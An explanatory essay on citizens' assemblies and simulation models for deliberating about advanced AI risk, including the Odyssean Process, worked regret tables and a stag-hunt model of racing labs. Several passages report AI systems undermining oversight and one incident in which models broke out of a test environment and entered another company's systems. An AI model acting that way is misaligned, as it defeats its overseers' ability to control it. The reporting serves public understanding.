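# Public deliberation about advanced AI risk, and whether simulation models help lay people reason about it

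## What public deliberation is, and what it means to give citizens a model

Public deliberation brings ordinary people into a public decision. They learn about a question, hear from people who work on it, discuss it with one another and report what they think. Most organised versions use a mini-public, a group that organisers choose by lot to resemble the population. The political scientist Robert Dahl proposed the idea in 1989, according to *Forms of Mini-publics* (Escobar and Elstub, 2017), but Ned Crosby had already set up the first citizens' juries in the United States in 1971. By October 2023 the OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy democracies, had counted 733 deliberative processes, according to DemocracyNext's *Assembling an Assembly Guide*. Their subjects range from abortion law to urban planning.

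Organisers have begun asking groups of citizens, such as the People's Panel on AI in Britain, to discuss artificial intelligence. Some also want to give participants a simplified model of how AI might develop, so that they can see what follows from different assumptions. One such proposal, the Odyssean Process, would combine computer modelling with citizens' assemblies.

### How a mini-public works

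A public authority usually commissions the process. It sets the question, promises to respond to the result, and hires a separate body to run the process so that the authority cannot steer the outcome. The organisers then choose participants by a two-stage lottery. In *Before the Assembly*, part of a guide by DemocracyNext, a non-profit institute that promotes these processes, they first send perhaps 10,000 to 30,000 invitations to people drawn purely at random. Everyone who accepts enters a second, stratified draw, in which the organisers set quotas so that the final group matches the population on gender, age, place and some marker of social class.

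Selection is weakest at the step in between, when people decide for themselves whether to answer the invitation. Young people, rural people and people on low incomes answer less often. Demographic quotas can correct the group's age profile but not its level of interest in the subject, and people who are keen on AI or worried about it probably reply more often than people who are indifferent. Some organisers therefore also set a quota for attitudes to the question.

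Next, the members learn about the subject. A group of specialists with differing views writes an information kit of 50 to 200 pages and lists expert witnesses and interested parties, who each get the same amount of time. Members question them and can ask for witnesses of their own. Organisers who want to use a model would introduce it at this stage. DemocracyNext already recommends games and field trips alongside the reading, so a model would fit into the process. But the group that prepares the kit would also handle the model, and whoever chooses its assumptions would have considerable influence over what members think is possible.

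Most of the talking happens in small groups, each with a trained facilitator who keeps confident speakers from taking over. Members weigh the options, draft recommendations, pass them between groups, revise them, and vote. Assemblies differ in how much support a recommendation needs. DemocracyNext's *During the Assembly* asks for 75–80% support before a recommendation enters the report. Česnulaitytė, in *Models of representative deliberative processes*, a chapter of an OECD comparison based on data up to 2020, found that assemblies most commonly decide by majority vote and often attach a minority report. A group split 60 to 40 would therefore issue a recommendation under majority rule but not under DemocracyNext's threshold. A claim that "the citizens recommended" something about AI is hard to interpret without knowing which rule they used.

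### Assembly, deliberative poll, public dialogue, survey

A citizens' assembly is a mini-public that meets over several days and writes recommendations. Many smaller ones are called citizens' juries or citizens' panels, and Česnulaitytė reserves the word "assembly" for the largest. The OECD had recorded only six of these as of 2020. They averaged 90 members and almost 19 days of meetings, spread over 47 weeks. Four full days is the usual minimum.

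A deliberative poll measures how participants' opinions change after they learn about an issue and discuss it. James Fishkin, now at Stanford, devised the method in 1988, and Stanford University's *What is Deliberative Polling®?* describes the steps. The organisers survey a random sample, send the participants balanced briefing papers and bring them together for a weekend. Small groups work out questions and put them to experts and politicians with competing views. Everyone then answers the original survey again. Participants don't have to reach agreement, and the poll reports the results for each question before and after deliberation. In a 2011 poll on Korean unification, the share of participants who wanted humanitarian aid to the North to continue regardless of the nuclear issue rose from 43% to 78%.

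Stanford University treats such shifts in opinion as the conclusions the public would reach if it had the chance to learn about the issue. A before-and-after comparison is not enough to support that claim, because opinions also change in response to the news, or because answering a survey makes people think. Organisers therefore usually survey a control group that does not deliberate.

Public dialogue is a mainly British format, used mainly for science and technology. Involve's *Public Dialogue* describes workshops, held over at least two days, in which scientists and policy makers talk in person with anywhere from 30 to several hundred participants. The organisers recruit a broadly representative group and want to learn what worries people and why, but they do not normally ask for specific recommendations. Weeks (2026), in *Sciencewise*, gives the example of a 2012 dialogue on an IVF technique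 that uses genetic material from three people to prevent inherited disease. Parliament approved the technique in 2015 with little controversy, and Weeks credits the dialogue with bringing out ethical concerns that the regulations could then address. The case illustrates the purpose of a dialogue, though Weeks directs the programme that supported it, and we cannot know what would have happened without it.

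An opinion survey records what people think when asked, without teaching them about the subject. That suits some purposes, such as estimating national opinion, which an assembly of 90 is far too small to do precisely. But when most respondents have never had reason to think about a subject, a survey mostly collects first impressions. Escobar and Elstub present the mini-public as an answer to this problem because it shows how people would deal with an issue if they had the time and resources to study it.

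### Why advanced AI risk is a hard subject

Advanced AI risk is the risk of very large harm from AI systems more capable than today's, including loss of human control and human extinction. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) defines loss of control as a situation in which advanced AI systems operate outside human control with no clear way for people to regain it. People might lose control gradually by handing over one decision after another, or systems might actively undermine the controls on them to pursue their own goals. Someone could also deliberately release a system that acts with great independence.

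Flood risk can be estimated from records of past floods, but there is no record of lost control over advanced AI, so nobody can check how well experts predict it. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) makes the same point about forecasts of human-level AI in general, noting that researchers know the systems well but have no track record on the question, and that their answers change substantially with its wording. The resulting estimates vary widely. *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* (Kauk, 2026) reanalysed a 2023 survey in which 1,321 AI researchers gave a probability that AI would cause human extinction or a similarly permanent loss of power. The median was 5%, the mean was 16%, and the middle 90% of answers ran from 0% to 70%.

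Participants who ask a chatbot at home will probably not learn that researchers disagree. Kauk put the same question to 241 language models, and the middle 90% of their answers lay between 3.5% and 15.8%. These answers likely reflect published surveys, so they suggest a consensus that researchers do not have.

Experts also disagree about how a capable system would escape control and whether today's systems show early signs of it. *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (2026) graded the available studies and arrived at "weak plausibility". It attributes the weak grade to the immaturity of the tests and explicitly declines to conclude that the risk is low. An expert witness who has ten minutes with an assembly will struggle to explain this to lay people, who would naturally take the grade as reassurance.

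AI also changes quickly. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) notes that models have, since January 2025, become better at planning and at undermining oversight, which makes them harder to evaluate. Half of the language models that Kauk queried in November 2026 had come out since early March. If an assembly took the OECD's average of 47 weeks, much of its first weekend's briefing would describe superseded systems by the time it finished.

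Specialists in planning use the term "deep uncertainty" for situations in which experts cannot agree on the right model, on the probabilities, or on how to value the outcomes. Advanced AI risk seems to meet all three conditions. How to value the outcomes is not a technical question, so a machine-learning researcher has no obvious advantage over a bus driver in judging how much delay to useful technology people should accept in exchange for a smaller chance of catastrophe. The bus driver will still need to understand roughly what the researchers are arguing about.

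### What a simulation model is

A simulation model is a set of explicit assumptions, usually run on a computer, that shows what follows when someone changes an input. As an invented example, suppose a score for AI capability takes 12 months to double, and AI speeds up AI research so that each doubling takes 10% less time than the one before (12 months, then 10.8, then 9.72, and so on). After five years the score has doubled six times, to 64 times its starting value. Without the speed-up it would have doubled five times, to 32 times its starting value. If research instead gets harder as the easy ideas run out, and each doubling takes 10% longer than the one before, the score doubles only four times in five years, to 16 times its starting value.

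The three settings give similar results at first, but very different ones after ten years. The slowing version gives a factor of 128 and the steady version 1,024. The accelerating version gives no finite answer, because 12 + 10.8 + 9.72 and all the later terms never add up to more than 120 months, so infinitely many doublings fit into the decade. No real technology does this. The infinity comes from an assumption that must break down somewhere, and the model doesn't show where. It also contains no evidence about which of the three settings is true. A citizen can still learn from it that a seemingly small disagreement about feedback becomes a huge disagreement about 2036, which is useful to know when two expert witnesses contradict each other.

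A simplified model is one that its makers have cut down until a non-specialist can use it in a session. Citizens may meet it in several forms, and the doubling example could take any of them:

- A calculator has boxes for the first doubling time and the percentage change, and returns a number.
- A causal loop diagram is a drawing of which factors raise or lower which others, including the feedback between them. Here one arrow would run from capability to research speed and another back again, with a second loop for ideas getting harder to find. It has no numbers, so participants can see that the two loops compete but not which of them wins.
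- An interactive simulator redraws a curve as the user drags a slider, and can include policies, such as a pause after the third doubling.
- In a role-play with rules, participants act as companies and governments, and the rules fix how much capability each gains per turn. This brings in rivalry and bargaining, which the arithmetic leaves out, at the price that the outcome depends on who is playing.

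### Language models in place of citizens

"Simulation" also has another meaning in this field. Some researchers give language models the profiles of real or imaginary citizens and have them debate one another, hoping to preview what a mini-public would conclude. Lower cost is a large part of the appeal. DemocracyNext puts the cost of a real assembly at from $47,500 for a small local one in Brazil to several million euros for a national one in France.

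*From Simulated Citizens to Simulated Deliberation* (Jang, Min and colleagues, September 2026) tested six language models against a real deliberative poll from 2017 on whether South Korea should resume building the Shin-Kori 5 and 6 nuclear reactors. Support for resuming hardly changed during the real panel's three-day session (59.3% before, 59.2% after), but all six simulated panels ended with a majority for halting construction. The results were roughly the same when the simulated participants could not see one another's arguments. Jang and colleagues conclude that such debates may be useful for surfacing arguments but cannot replace a real public.

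A simulated citizen also lacks a short list of assumptions that a participant can read, dispute and change, and such a list is what makes a simulation model worth showing to anyone.

### Where views differ

People who argue about whether mini-publics should take up advanced AI risk, and whether models should guide them, disagree on four questions.

- Can lay people reason competently about it? Escobar and Elstub, who had run seven mini-publics themselves, hold that citizens with enough time and support can handle complex debates. Critics can reply that on most past topics the experts at least agreed on the basic facts.
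- Do models improve that reasoning? They might reveal consequences that talk alone would miss. They might also lend one modeller's guesses the authority of a computer.
- How should organisers present the uncertainty? They could offer a single probability, a range, a handful of scenarios or a frank statement that nobody knows, and each may push participants somewhere different.
- Does any of this influence decisions? Policy influence means a change in a decision that would not have happened without the deliberation. Landemore (2026), in *Let The People Set The Pace Of Frontier AI*, has high hopes here, and argues that a citizens' assembly representing all of humanity, independent of governments and AI companies, could slow the development of dangerously powerful AI. A more modest view is that deliberation mainly improves comprehension, meaning what participants can be shown to understand afterwards,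 and that governments and companies will go on deciding much as they would have anyway.

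## The case for giving citizens models

An assembly on advanced AI will hear expert witnesses who disagree about how likely a catastrophe is. Supporters of giving citizens models think that if members can see which policies turn out badly under which assumptions, they may be able to agree on a policy while still disagreeing about the odds. Supporters consider this better than siding with the most convincing witness or concluding that the subject is too uncertain to say anything about.

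Much of this thinking comes from decision making under deep uncertainty, a family of methods that Robert Lempert and other researchers developed at RAND, an American research institute. Lempert hopes these methods can also repair the broken conversation between policy experts, decision-makers and the public, an argument summarised in The Living Library's *Decision Making under Deep Uncertainty and the Great Acceleration*. The methods use several models instead of one, allow for learning as events unfold, and have people work out robust solutions together.

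Water managers have used these methods for years because they can't predict rainfall decades ahead. The Delta Independent Science Board's *Understanding Decision-Making Under Deep Uncertainty* (2024) explains the methods to people concerned with California's main river delta. Using them on AI, with citizens chosen by lot, is much newer.

### Finding out what a disagreement is about

A simple model can show citizens where expert witnesses disagree. Suppose one witness tells an assembly that licensing AI developers would keep dangerous systems off the market, and another says it would only create paperwork. To a listener, one just sounds more optimistic than the other. Now suppose both have to enter two estimates in a calculator: the share of dangerous systems the law would cover, and the share of those that inspectors would catch. Both enter 90% for the first estimate. For the second, the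 first witness enters 80% and the other 20%, so one expects licensing to stop 72% of dangerous systems and the other expects 18%. Members can now see that the disagreement is about inspections, and they can ask for another witness who knows about them.

This is the most modest claim for models and probably the easiest to believe, because it doesn't depend on the calculator being accurate. But each witness's view has to fit into the calculator's boxes, and there is no box for a witness who thinks licensing would entrench the largest companies. An advocate of models would answer that the group should add one, and that a missing box is easier to notice than an omission in an hour of testimony.

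Builders of participatory models take this further and have the group draw the model itself. If one person thinks competition makes AI companies careless, and another thinks it makes them careful because a serious accident would ruin them, they can draw both arrows on a causal loop diagram, with opposite signs, and discuss when each applies. *Artificial Canaries* (Cremer and Whittlestone, 2024) proposes a similar method, which combines expert elicitation, a structured way of collecting and combining experts' judgements, with causal graphs that the participants build together. The aim is to identify milestones in AI progress and how they depend on one another. A milestone that many later developments depend on makes a good early warning, or "canary", after the birds that miners took underground to detect bad air. In this method, the participants are experts, and the public benefits later by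 knowing what to watch for.

Models can also show the effect of delays, which are hard to follow in conversation. In the earlier example, a capability score doubles every 12 months at first. Suppose that after five years a government decides to license AI developers, then needs two more years to write the rules and hire inspectors. If each doubling takes 10% longer than the one before, the score doubles once during the wait. If doublings take a steady 12 months, it doubles twice. If each takes 10% less time, it doubles five times, and the inspectors start work on systems that score 32 times as high as those that existed when the government made its decision. A participant with a slider for the date of the decision could see that deciding a year earlier would halve that factor to 16.

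Most people would not guess these numbers, so the example is a reasonable argument that a simulator can teach something. Whether participants actually learn it has to be tested, and trials of simplified models in other fields provide relevant evidence.

### Comparing policies without agreeing on the odds

The more ambitious claim is that models let people choose well without a forecast. In the usual approach, called consolidative modelling, analysts put everything they know into one model and treat the output as their best guess. In *The Odyssean Process* (2023), the Odyssean Institute, a think tank that works on catastrophic risks, accepts that this is legitimate but complains that people often use it to confirm their biases or oversimplify problems. The Institute prefers exploratory modelling, which means running a model under many different assumptions to see where policies fail. It argues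 that this works even when people disagree about which theories to use.

In a small invented example, an assembly is considering three policies for advanced AI: voluntary standards, a licensing system and a pause in development. The modellers describe three futures and give each policy a loss in each future. A loss of 0 means no harm, and higher numbers are worse. The losses cover harm from AI and harm from going without useful technology.

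| Policy | Slow progress | Fast and controllable | Fast and hard to control |
|---|---|---|---|
| Voluntary standards | 5 | 10 | 90 |
| Licensing | 15 | 20 | 40 |
| Pause | 40 | 50 | 20 |

No policy is best in every future. Voluntary standards have the smallest downside in the first two futures but are disastrous in the third. A pause is the best choice if AI turns out to be hard to control, but a serious mistake otherwise.

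One way to compare the policies is by regret, which is how much worse a policy does in a given future than the best available policy for that future. The lowest losses in the three columns are 5, 10 and 20. Subtracting these from each column gives the regrets:

| Policy | Slow progress | Fast and controllable | Fast and hard to control | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Voluntary standards | 0 | 0 | 70 | 70 |
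| Licensing | 10 | 10 | 20 | 20 |
| Pause | 35 | 40 | 0 | 40 |

If the assembly chooses licensing, it will end up at most 20 points worse off than if it had known the future in advance. The gap could be as large as 40 points with a pause and 70 with voluntary standards. By this measure, licensing is the most robust of the three policies, and the assembly can reach that conclusion without anyone stating a probability.

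Members who do have probabilities in mind can check whether they would choose differently. Let *p* be the probability of the third future, and suppose that the first two are equally likely, so that each has a probability of (1 − *p*)/2. The expected loss of each policy is the average of its three losses, weighted by these probabilities:

- Voluntary standards: 7.5(1 − *p*) + 90*p* = 7.5 + 82.5*p*
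- Licensing: 17.5(1 − *p*) + 40*p* = 17.5 + 22.5*p*
- Pause: 45(1 − *p*) + 20*p* = 45 − 25*p*

Licensing has a lower expected loss than voluntary standards when 60*p* is more than 10, so when *p* is above about 17%. It has a lower expected loss than a pause when 47.5*p* is less than 27.5, so when *p* is below about 58%. A member who puts the chance of the third future at 20% and another who puts it at 55% can therefore vote the same way without agreeing on the probability.

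A member who puts the chance of the third future at 5% should still prefer voluntary standards, and one who puts it at 70% should prefer a pause. In the survey that Kauk reanalysed, AI researchers' estimates of the chance of extinction or a similarly permanent loss of power covered that whole range. That event is narrower than the third future here, since a system could be hard to control without causing either outcome. But the spread of estimates suggests that a table like this one would reduce disagreement among experts without ending it.

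### When one number changes the answer

The result depends heavily on the loss of 40 for licensing in the third future. If a sceptical witness persuaded the modellers to raise it to 75, the largest regret for licensing would rise from 20 to 55 (75 − 20). The largest regret for a pause would stay at 40, so a pause would become the most robust policy. The ranking by regret changes when the loss passes 60.

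The change also removes the common ground between members who assign different probabilities. At a loss of 75, licensing, which looked like a sensible compromise in the first table, no longer has the lowest expected loss at any value of *p*. Members who put the chance of the third future below about 35% should prefer voluntary standards, and those who put it higher should prefer a pause.

Sceptics see this as evidence of how easily one number can produce a recommendation, while advocates see it as the main benefit of the exercise, because it shows the assembly which number to examine. If the harm falls in proportion to the share of dangerous systems that licensing stops, the pessimistic witness's 18% would reduce the loss of 90 under voluntary standards to about 74, which is very close to the second version of the table. Reducing the loss to the original 40 would require licensing to stop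 about 56% of dangerous systems, and reaching the tipping point of 60 would require it to stop a third. If the law covers 90% of dangerous systems, inspectors would need to catch about 37% of those covered to reach the tipping point. The members started with a vague argument about whether licensing works, and they can now ask an expert whether inspectors could catch more than that share.

The choice of regret as the measure also matters, because removing one policy from the list can reverse the ranking of the others. If the disputed loss is 55, between the two versions, and all three policies are on the list, licensing has a largest regret of 35 and a pause has 40, so licensing is more robust. If the organisers then drop voluntary standards, on the grounds that nobody supports them, licensing becomes the best option in the first two futures, and the lowest losses there rise to 15 and 20.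 The largest regret for a pause falls to 30 while licensing stays at 35, so a pause is now more robust, although neither policy has changed. An assembly that uses regret therefore needs to know who decided which policies to compare.

Members who find regret too strange could instead set a limit on the loss they will accept and count the futures in which each policy stays within it. In the original table, licensing is the only policy that stays under 45 in all three futures. With a limit of 30, licensing and voluntary standards each meet it in two futures and a pause meets it in one. Advocates of the approach think citizens, not modellers, should set the limit, because it is a judgement about how much harm is tolerable.

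### From nine cells to millions of runs

A real exploratory study would replace the nine cells with a very large number of runs. The modellers would list the uncertain inputs, such as how fast capability grows, how many developers comply, and how long it takes to notice a dangerous system. Ten inputs with five possible settings each give almost 9.8 million combinations, so analysts usually run a sample spread across them. They then search for what the runs in which a policy did badly have in common. They might find that licensing mostly fails where capability doubles in less than six months and inspectors also catch fewer than a third of dangerous systems.

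An assembly would need only that last sentence, not the runs themselves. The sentence describes, in terms a non-specialist can discuss, the kind of world in which a policy fails. Members could ask witnesses whether such a world is plausible and what would reveal that it was arriving. Experts still supply a great deal, but members receive it as conditions under which a policy fails. This is roughly how the approach differs from asking experts to vote on a probability.

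The analysts also have to decide which futures to include. The invented table has a future in which progress is fast and systems are hard to control, but none in which progress is slow and systems are still hard to control. Leaving it out assumes that slow progress would allow enough time to solve the control problem. Cross-impact balance analysis makes such choices less arbitrary. Experts list the main developments and score how strongly each one encourages or discourages the others, and the analysts keep the combinations that are consistent with the scores. This takes a lot of expert time, so small projects can consider only a few developments. An assembly member who noticed the missing column could ask for it, which is harder when a witness has described three scenarios in a speech.

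### The Odyssean Process, step by step

The Odyssean Process combines expert elicitation, exploratory modelling and a citizens' assembly. The Odyssean Institute wrote in 2023 that nobody had yet used all three together. For their separate records, the Institute points to Room for the River, a Dutch flood-protection programme that plans more than 40 years ahead, to public deliberation in Ireland and Taiwan, and to the World Health Organization's use of expert elicitation. These examples show only that each component can work alone, on subjects other than AI. The Institute expects the components to strengthen one another and says it wants to test this.

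The Process begins with a horizon scan, a systematic search for early signs of trends and threats. Wintle et al. (2024) warn that people who scan by hand are prone to bias and that structured methods are essential to limit it. This bias matters because every later stage of the Process depends on the scan. If the scanners are mostly machine-learning researchers, they may list many ways for an AI system to deceive its developers but overlook what happens when a welfare office comes to depend on one. Members of an assembly that meets later would find such an omission hard to spot.

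Experts then give structured judgements about the issues the scan raised. The Institute's white paper draws on a procedure called IDEA, for "investigate, discuss, estimate, aggregate". Each expert researches a question and makes a private estimate, sees the other estimates without names, discusses the differences and makes a second private estimate. The organisers then combine the second estimates. Keeping estimates private makes it harder for a famous participant to sway the others. One reader of the white paper objected that good reasoning predicts accuracy better than expertise does. The Institute answered that it wants broad and diverse groups of experts, which addresses part of the problem.

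For exploratory modelling, the spread of experts' estimates matters at least as much as their average. If experts estimate that inspectors would catch anywhere from 20% to 80% of dangerous systems, modellers can run the whole range to see whether the disagreement affects the choice of policy. If it doesn't, the assembly need not resolve it. To save time, the Institute plans to look for existing open models before building new ones, and to run the modelling alongside an assembly that lasts a few months.

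A reader suggested illustrating the Process with the choice of colours for a new metro line. The Institute replied that the Process is meant for much harder problems, but it sketched the steps. In an assembly, around 100 citizens would identify their values, possible solutions and uncertainties, and then work with the analysts on plans that satisfy several criteria at once. In the AI example, each loss combines several criteria. A loss of 50 for a pause might include delayed medicines, lost income and the frustration of researchers, and somebody has to decide how these compare with a small chance of catastrophe. An assembly could ask the modellers to report each kind of loss separately and then set the weights itself.

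When citizens should see the expert material is less settled. The Odyssean Institute's account of its work lists the horizon scan, then the modelling, then a citizens' jury or assembly. A reader objected that ordinary people could not check such sophisticated techniques, so whoever ran the modelling could neutralise the democratic part. But the Institute replied that it preferred a different order, similar to the approach of Missions Publiques, an organisation that runs citizen deliberations. Members would first deliberate on their own, then help define what the modellers should count as a good outcome, and only afterwards see the experts' findings.

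The second order is much easier to defend because citizens state what they care about before anyone shows them a graph, and the modellers have to work to that statement. In the first, citizens can accept or complain about a finished model. The reader also suggested having several expert teams bring competing models, which would help members notice when a result depended on one team's assumptions. The Institute's further safeguard is to teach members the limits of the models during the learning phase. It cites Erica Thompson's book *Escape from Model Land*, which warns against mistaking a model for the world it represents.

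The last element is iteration, in which experts, modellers and citizens go through further rounds and each group's work changes what the next one does. In the AI example, an assembly dissatisfied with all three policies might propose a fourth, which licenses developers now and prepares a pause that begins automatically if an agreed warning sign appears. Suppose the modellers estimate its losses in the three futures at 16, 22 and 28. These are slightly higher than the losses from ordinary licensing in the first two futures, because preparing the pause adds to them, and much lower in the third. The new policy's largest regret is 12, compared with 20 for ordinary licensing.

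That advantage depends on the warning coming in time. If it comes late and the loss in the third future is more than 40, ordinary licensing has the smaller maximum regret again. The assembly could therefore ask the experts how early the warning sign would appear and how often it would be a false alarm. Cremer and Whittlestone's canaries are candidates for such signs. Dutch water planners also plan a first step now and later steps that depend on what happens. The Institute sees this kind of plan as the way to prepare for surprises.

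### Why involve citizens at all

A critic could accept the arguments about robustness and regret and still leave the job to civil servants. One reader made a similar objection to the Odyssean Institute, noting that the best-known successes of citizens' assemblies concern moral questions such as abortion, and that local participation in British planning decisions has arguably led people to block construction that would benefit society. The Institute replied that catastrophic risks have, if anything, a larger moral component. Which risks to put first, whom to regard as vulnerable and which dangerous technologies to pursue anyway are all value judgements, and a technocratic process would make them implicitly.

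The invented table supports that reply up to a point. A civil servant who filled in the 50 for a pause would be expressing a moral judgement as a number, and an assembly could at least dispute it. The planning example is more difficult, because residents who block a housing development would have to live with its drawbacks but would share its benefits with everyone else, so their vote can be rational and still bad for the country. The Institute believes that repeated rounds of work by experts, modellers and citizens can bring these wider effects into members' judgements. A national assembly on AI would also have less of a local interest to protect. But most people who would suffer from a catastrophe live outside the assembly's country, and a model will include their losses only if someone decides to put them in.

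Another worry is speed, since many bad government decisions come from a lack of time, not a lack of method. The Institute answers that the Process is for preparation. Badly prepared governments can also act fast in an emergency, but they have less ready to use. It cites Taiwan, which had built up testing and tracing after SARS and could use them against Covid-19. By analogy, an assembly could decide in advance which warning signs should trigger a pause in AI development, and a government could then act on that decision within days. This is a good argument for deliberating early, but a weaker one for a long process about a technology that changes within months, unless someone updates the model after the assembly ends.

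### The first run, on AI in Britain

The Odyssean Institute has chosen AI as the topic of the first run of the whole Process. AI risk experts carried out foresight exercises in February 2026, and the Institute then began what it calls the main phase, a National Citizens' Assembly on AI in the United Kingdom, due to end in November 2026. It also announced that it was recruiting fellows to help with causal loop modelling of interconnected risks.

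The announcement omits the assembly's size, how the organisers chose its members, and the rule for adopting recommendations. It also names no public authority that asked for the assembly or promised to respond to it. Web and news searches in early December 2026 found no further details of the design and no results. The Institute is preparing a documentary for early 2027, which it hopes will spread the method in a form others can repeat.

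Two other projects are easy to confuse with this one. Balzer (2026) describes a foresight framework that the Institute has applied to AI governance in India and to nuclear-risk resilience. The framework starts from historical weaknesses, develops scenarios for overcoming them and examines those scenarios over the long term, including a preferred future. *The People's Charter*, a web page of the British grassroots movement House of the People, lists an "AI Sitting" of the movement's own citizens' assembly. That assembly's first sitting brought 85 citizens together in London for three days in July 2025 and covered subjects such as wealth taxes and political corruption. It is unclear whether the AI Sitting is connected with the Odyssean assembly.

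It is also unclear how much modelling the members of the Odyssean assembly saw. The Institute was still recruiting people for the causal loop work as the assembly phase approached, and it described the intended product as a resource for AI safety researchers and policy makers. Members may have worked with an early version, or with the experts' findings in another form. Even a finished causal loop diagram would give them only some of the benefits the theory predicts. It could show that competition between companies and the difficulty of inspecting their systems make each other worse, and it could prompt someone to ask about a missing arrow. Members could compare a licence with a pause in the way the table does only if the modellers also put numbers on the arrows.

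## The cases against models and against lay assemblies

The Odyssean Process would show citizens the whole problem, including the experts' disagreement about how dangerous AI is. Many supporters of citizens' assemblies would have members decide only what society values and how much risk it should accept, and leave the technical facts to specialists. Other critics would keep the assembly but drop the model, and some would drop both.

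### Values for citizens, facts for experts

Claudia Chwalisz of DemocracyNext argued in a speech, summarised in the organisation's *Public deliberation can’t be an afterthought in AI governance*, that experts can say what is possible but the public has to work out what is desirable. *The urban right to AI* (2026), on AI in streets and other public spaces, uses the same idea to answer critics who say that citizens lack expertise. Residents would control the objectives, the constraints and the acceptable risks, and experts would work within those limits.

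The argument is strong because somebody already decides how much risk is acceptable. *AI Governance Is Being Decided Now* (Austin, 2026) quotes Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, as saying the world should accept "some bad things happening" in return for AI's benefits. That is a value judgement, and Altman's technical knowledge gives it no special authority. The companies' own limits are also not very firm. *If AI has a one-in-five chance of destroying us* (The Business Times) reports that nine of the 12 leading AI companies set thresholds for when a model calls for caution, then moved them as competition increased.

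*What an AI Citizens’ Assembly Should—and Should Not—Decide* (Xiyue, 2026) divides the work more finely, into four tasks. A recent incident shows how the tasks differ. During testing, OpenAI models broke out of their environment, reached the internet and got into the systems of Hugging Face, another AI company (Eunews, *AI, Europe Must Build the Other Road*, 2026).

- Diagnosis means working out how the models escaped. Xiyue would leave this to specialists, because an assembly is too slow, lacks the knowledge, and might spread details that are dangerous to share.
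- Emergency response means deciding what to do that day. An assembly can't meet in time, but it could set the limits in advance, for instance by saying how long officials may shut a system down before they need a court's approval.
- Review means judging afterwards whether the company and the officials acted acceptably, which Xiyue thinks suits an assembly well.
- Articulating values means saying how much risk of such escapes society should bear, and for what benefits. Xiyue considers assemblies exceptionally well suited to this, and points to the French Citizens' Convention for Climate, which turned a long-term emissions target into concrete proposals while discussing who should carry the burden.

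This is more useful to an organiser than a distinction between facts and values alone, because it also covers when to convene people. But the French convention began with a target, which an assembly on advanced AI lacks, and the experts who might supply one disagree about whether there is much danger to reduce.

### An assembly that sets the pace

The most ambitious proposal of this kind would let citizens decide how fast frontier AI (the most capable systems) should advance. In September 2026 Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, called for a slower pace, and Altman and Elon Musk quickly agreed. Landemore and Audrey Tang, Taiwan's cyber ambassador, argue that agreement among chief executives won't stop the race, because each company fears its rivals will carry on, and the American and Chinese governments fear the same of each other.

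Landemore and Tang compare the situation to a stag hunt, a game named after a parable by Rousseau. Hunters can catch a stag only if all of them hold their positions, but any of them could leave to catch a hare alone. Everyone prefers a share of the stag, so a hunter leaves only after losing faith in the others. The remedy is assurance, which requires a way to verify what others are doing and a witness all sides believe. Anthropic and OpenAI have promised to let in independent evaluators, but Landemore and Tang doubt that evaluators who are engaged by the labs and apply the labs' own risk thresholds can reassure a rival government. They think an assembly that represents humanity and answers to neither labs nor governments might be able to. Patel and Wilson had already argued for a global assembly on similar grounds in *Could a Global Citizens' Assembly Rebalance the Nationalist AI Arms Race?*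 (2025).

The comparison depends on how large the players think the danger is. With invented numbers, suppose that two labs each gain 10 if both slow down. A lab that races gains 15 from doing so, whatever its rival does, but racing by either lab brings a probability *r* of a catastrophe that costs each of them 100. Racing is then worth 15 − 100*r*, and slowing down alone is worth −100*r*. If a lab thinks its rival will slow down with probability *q*, slowing down is worth 10*q* − 100*r*(1 − *q*), which is more than racing is worth when

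*q* > 15 / (10 + 100*r*)

A lab that puts the risk at 20% should slow down if it is more than 50% confident that its rival will slow down too. At 10%, it needs to be more than 75% confident. At 5% or less, the lab prefers to race however much it trusts its rival.

A credible witness can raise *q*, but this helps only players who already believe that *r* is fairly high. Eunews notes that President Trump dismissed the September warnings as exaggerated and that China's foreign ministry complained of fearmongering. If both governments mean this, a lack of trust is not the main obstacle between them. Supporters could answer that a global assembly might persuade governments, or their voters, to take the danger more seriously. It might, but the assembly would then be influencing beliefs about a fact, which the division of labour leaves to experts.

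### When the disputed fact is the size of the risk

Facts and values are easy to separate when experts can supply the numbers a decision depends on. Suppose inspectors test 100 AI systems for a tendency to escape control. A strict version of the test catches 95% of dangerous systems but also flags 30% of safe ones. A lenient version catches 70% and flags 5%. If ten of the systems are dangerous, the strict test will on average miss 2.5 fewer of them and hold back 22.5 more safe ones. It is better if missing a dangerous system is more than nine times as bad as holding back a safe one. If an assembly discussed how bad each mistake is and settled on a ratio of, say, 50, the inspectors would use the strict test.

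But if only one system in 100 is dangerous, the strict test prevents 0.25 misses and causes 24.75 extra false alarms. It is worth using only if the ratio is above 99, so with the citizens' ratio still at 50, the inspectors should use the lenient test. Two experts who accept everything the assembly said about values can still reach opposite policies if they disagree about how many systems are dangerous.

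Estimates of the chance of catastrophe differ by at least this much. Evan Hubinger, a researcher at Anthropic, puts the chance that AI kills everyone within a decade above 10%, according to Common Dreams' *Facing Up to the Existential Risk of Unaligned AI*. If an assembly decided that society should tolerate at most a 10% chance of catastrophe, AI development would be acceptable by the median estimate in the survey that Kauk reanalysed (5%) but unacceptable by the mean (16%). Someone, probably a statistician, would have to choose between the median and the mean, and the choice would look like a technicality.

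The best reply is to let citizens decide how to act while the experts disagree. They might decide, for example, that development should stop unless three quarters of a broad panel of experts put the risk below 1%. Choosing how cautious to be doesn't require technical training. But someone still has to decide who sits on the panel. The people who know most about the newest systems work for the companies that build them, and an assembly would have to decide whether that makes them more or less reliable as witnesses.

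Even a careful design leaves some value judgements with the experts. *Earning a Social License for Transformative AI* (Frazier, 2026) proposes a council of 100 randomly chosen Americans who would serve for two years after a three-month briefing. They would select three "constitutions", documents that set out the values an AI model should follow, and a company would have to adopt one of the three to win federal contracts. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation, a government body, would test how models trained on each constitution behave, but would not choose any itself. However, it would also help write the briefing material and screen the candidate constitutions for "undue" risks, and deciding how much risk is undue is the kind of value judgement the council exists to make.

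Citizens have at least once judged a disputed technical risk for themselves. In 1976 Harvard wanted to build a laboratory for recombinant DNA research, which splices genes from one species into another, and scientists publicly disagreed about it. Observer's *When the Future Came to City Hall* (2026) describes how Cambridge, Massachusetts, convened a review board that included a nurse, a nun, an engineer and a former mayor. After months of hearings, the board let the research go ahead under safeguards similar to those scientists had recommended at the Asilomar conference in 1975.

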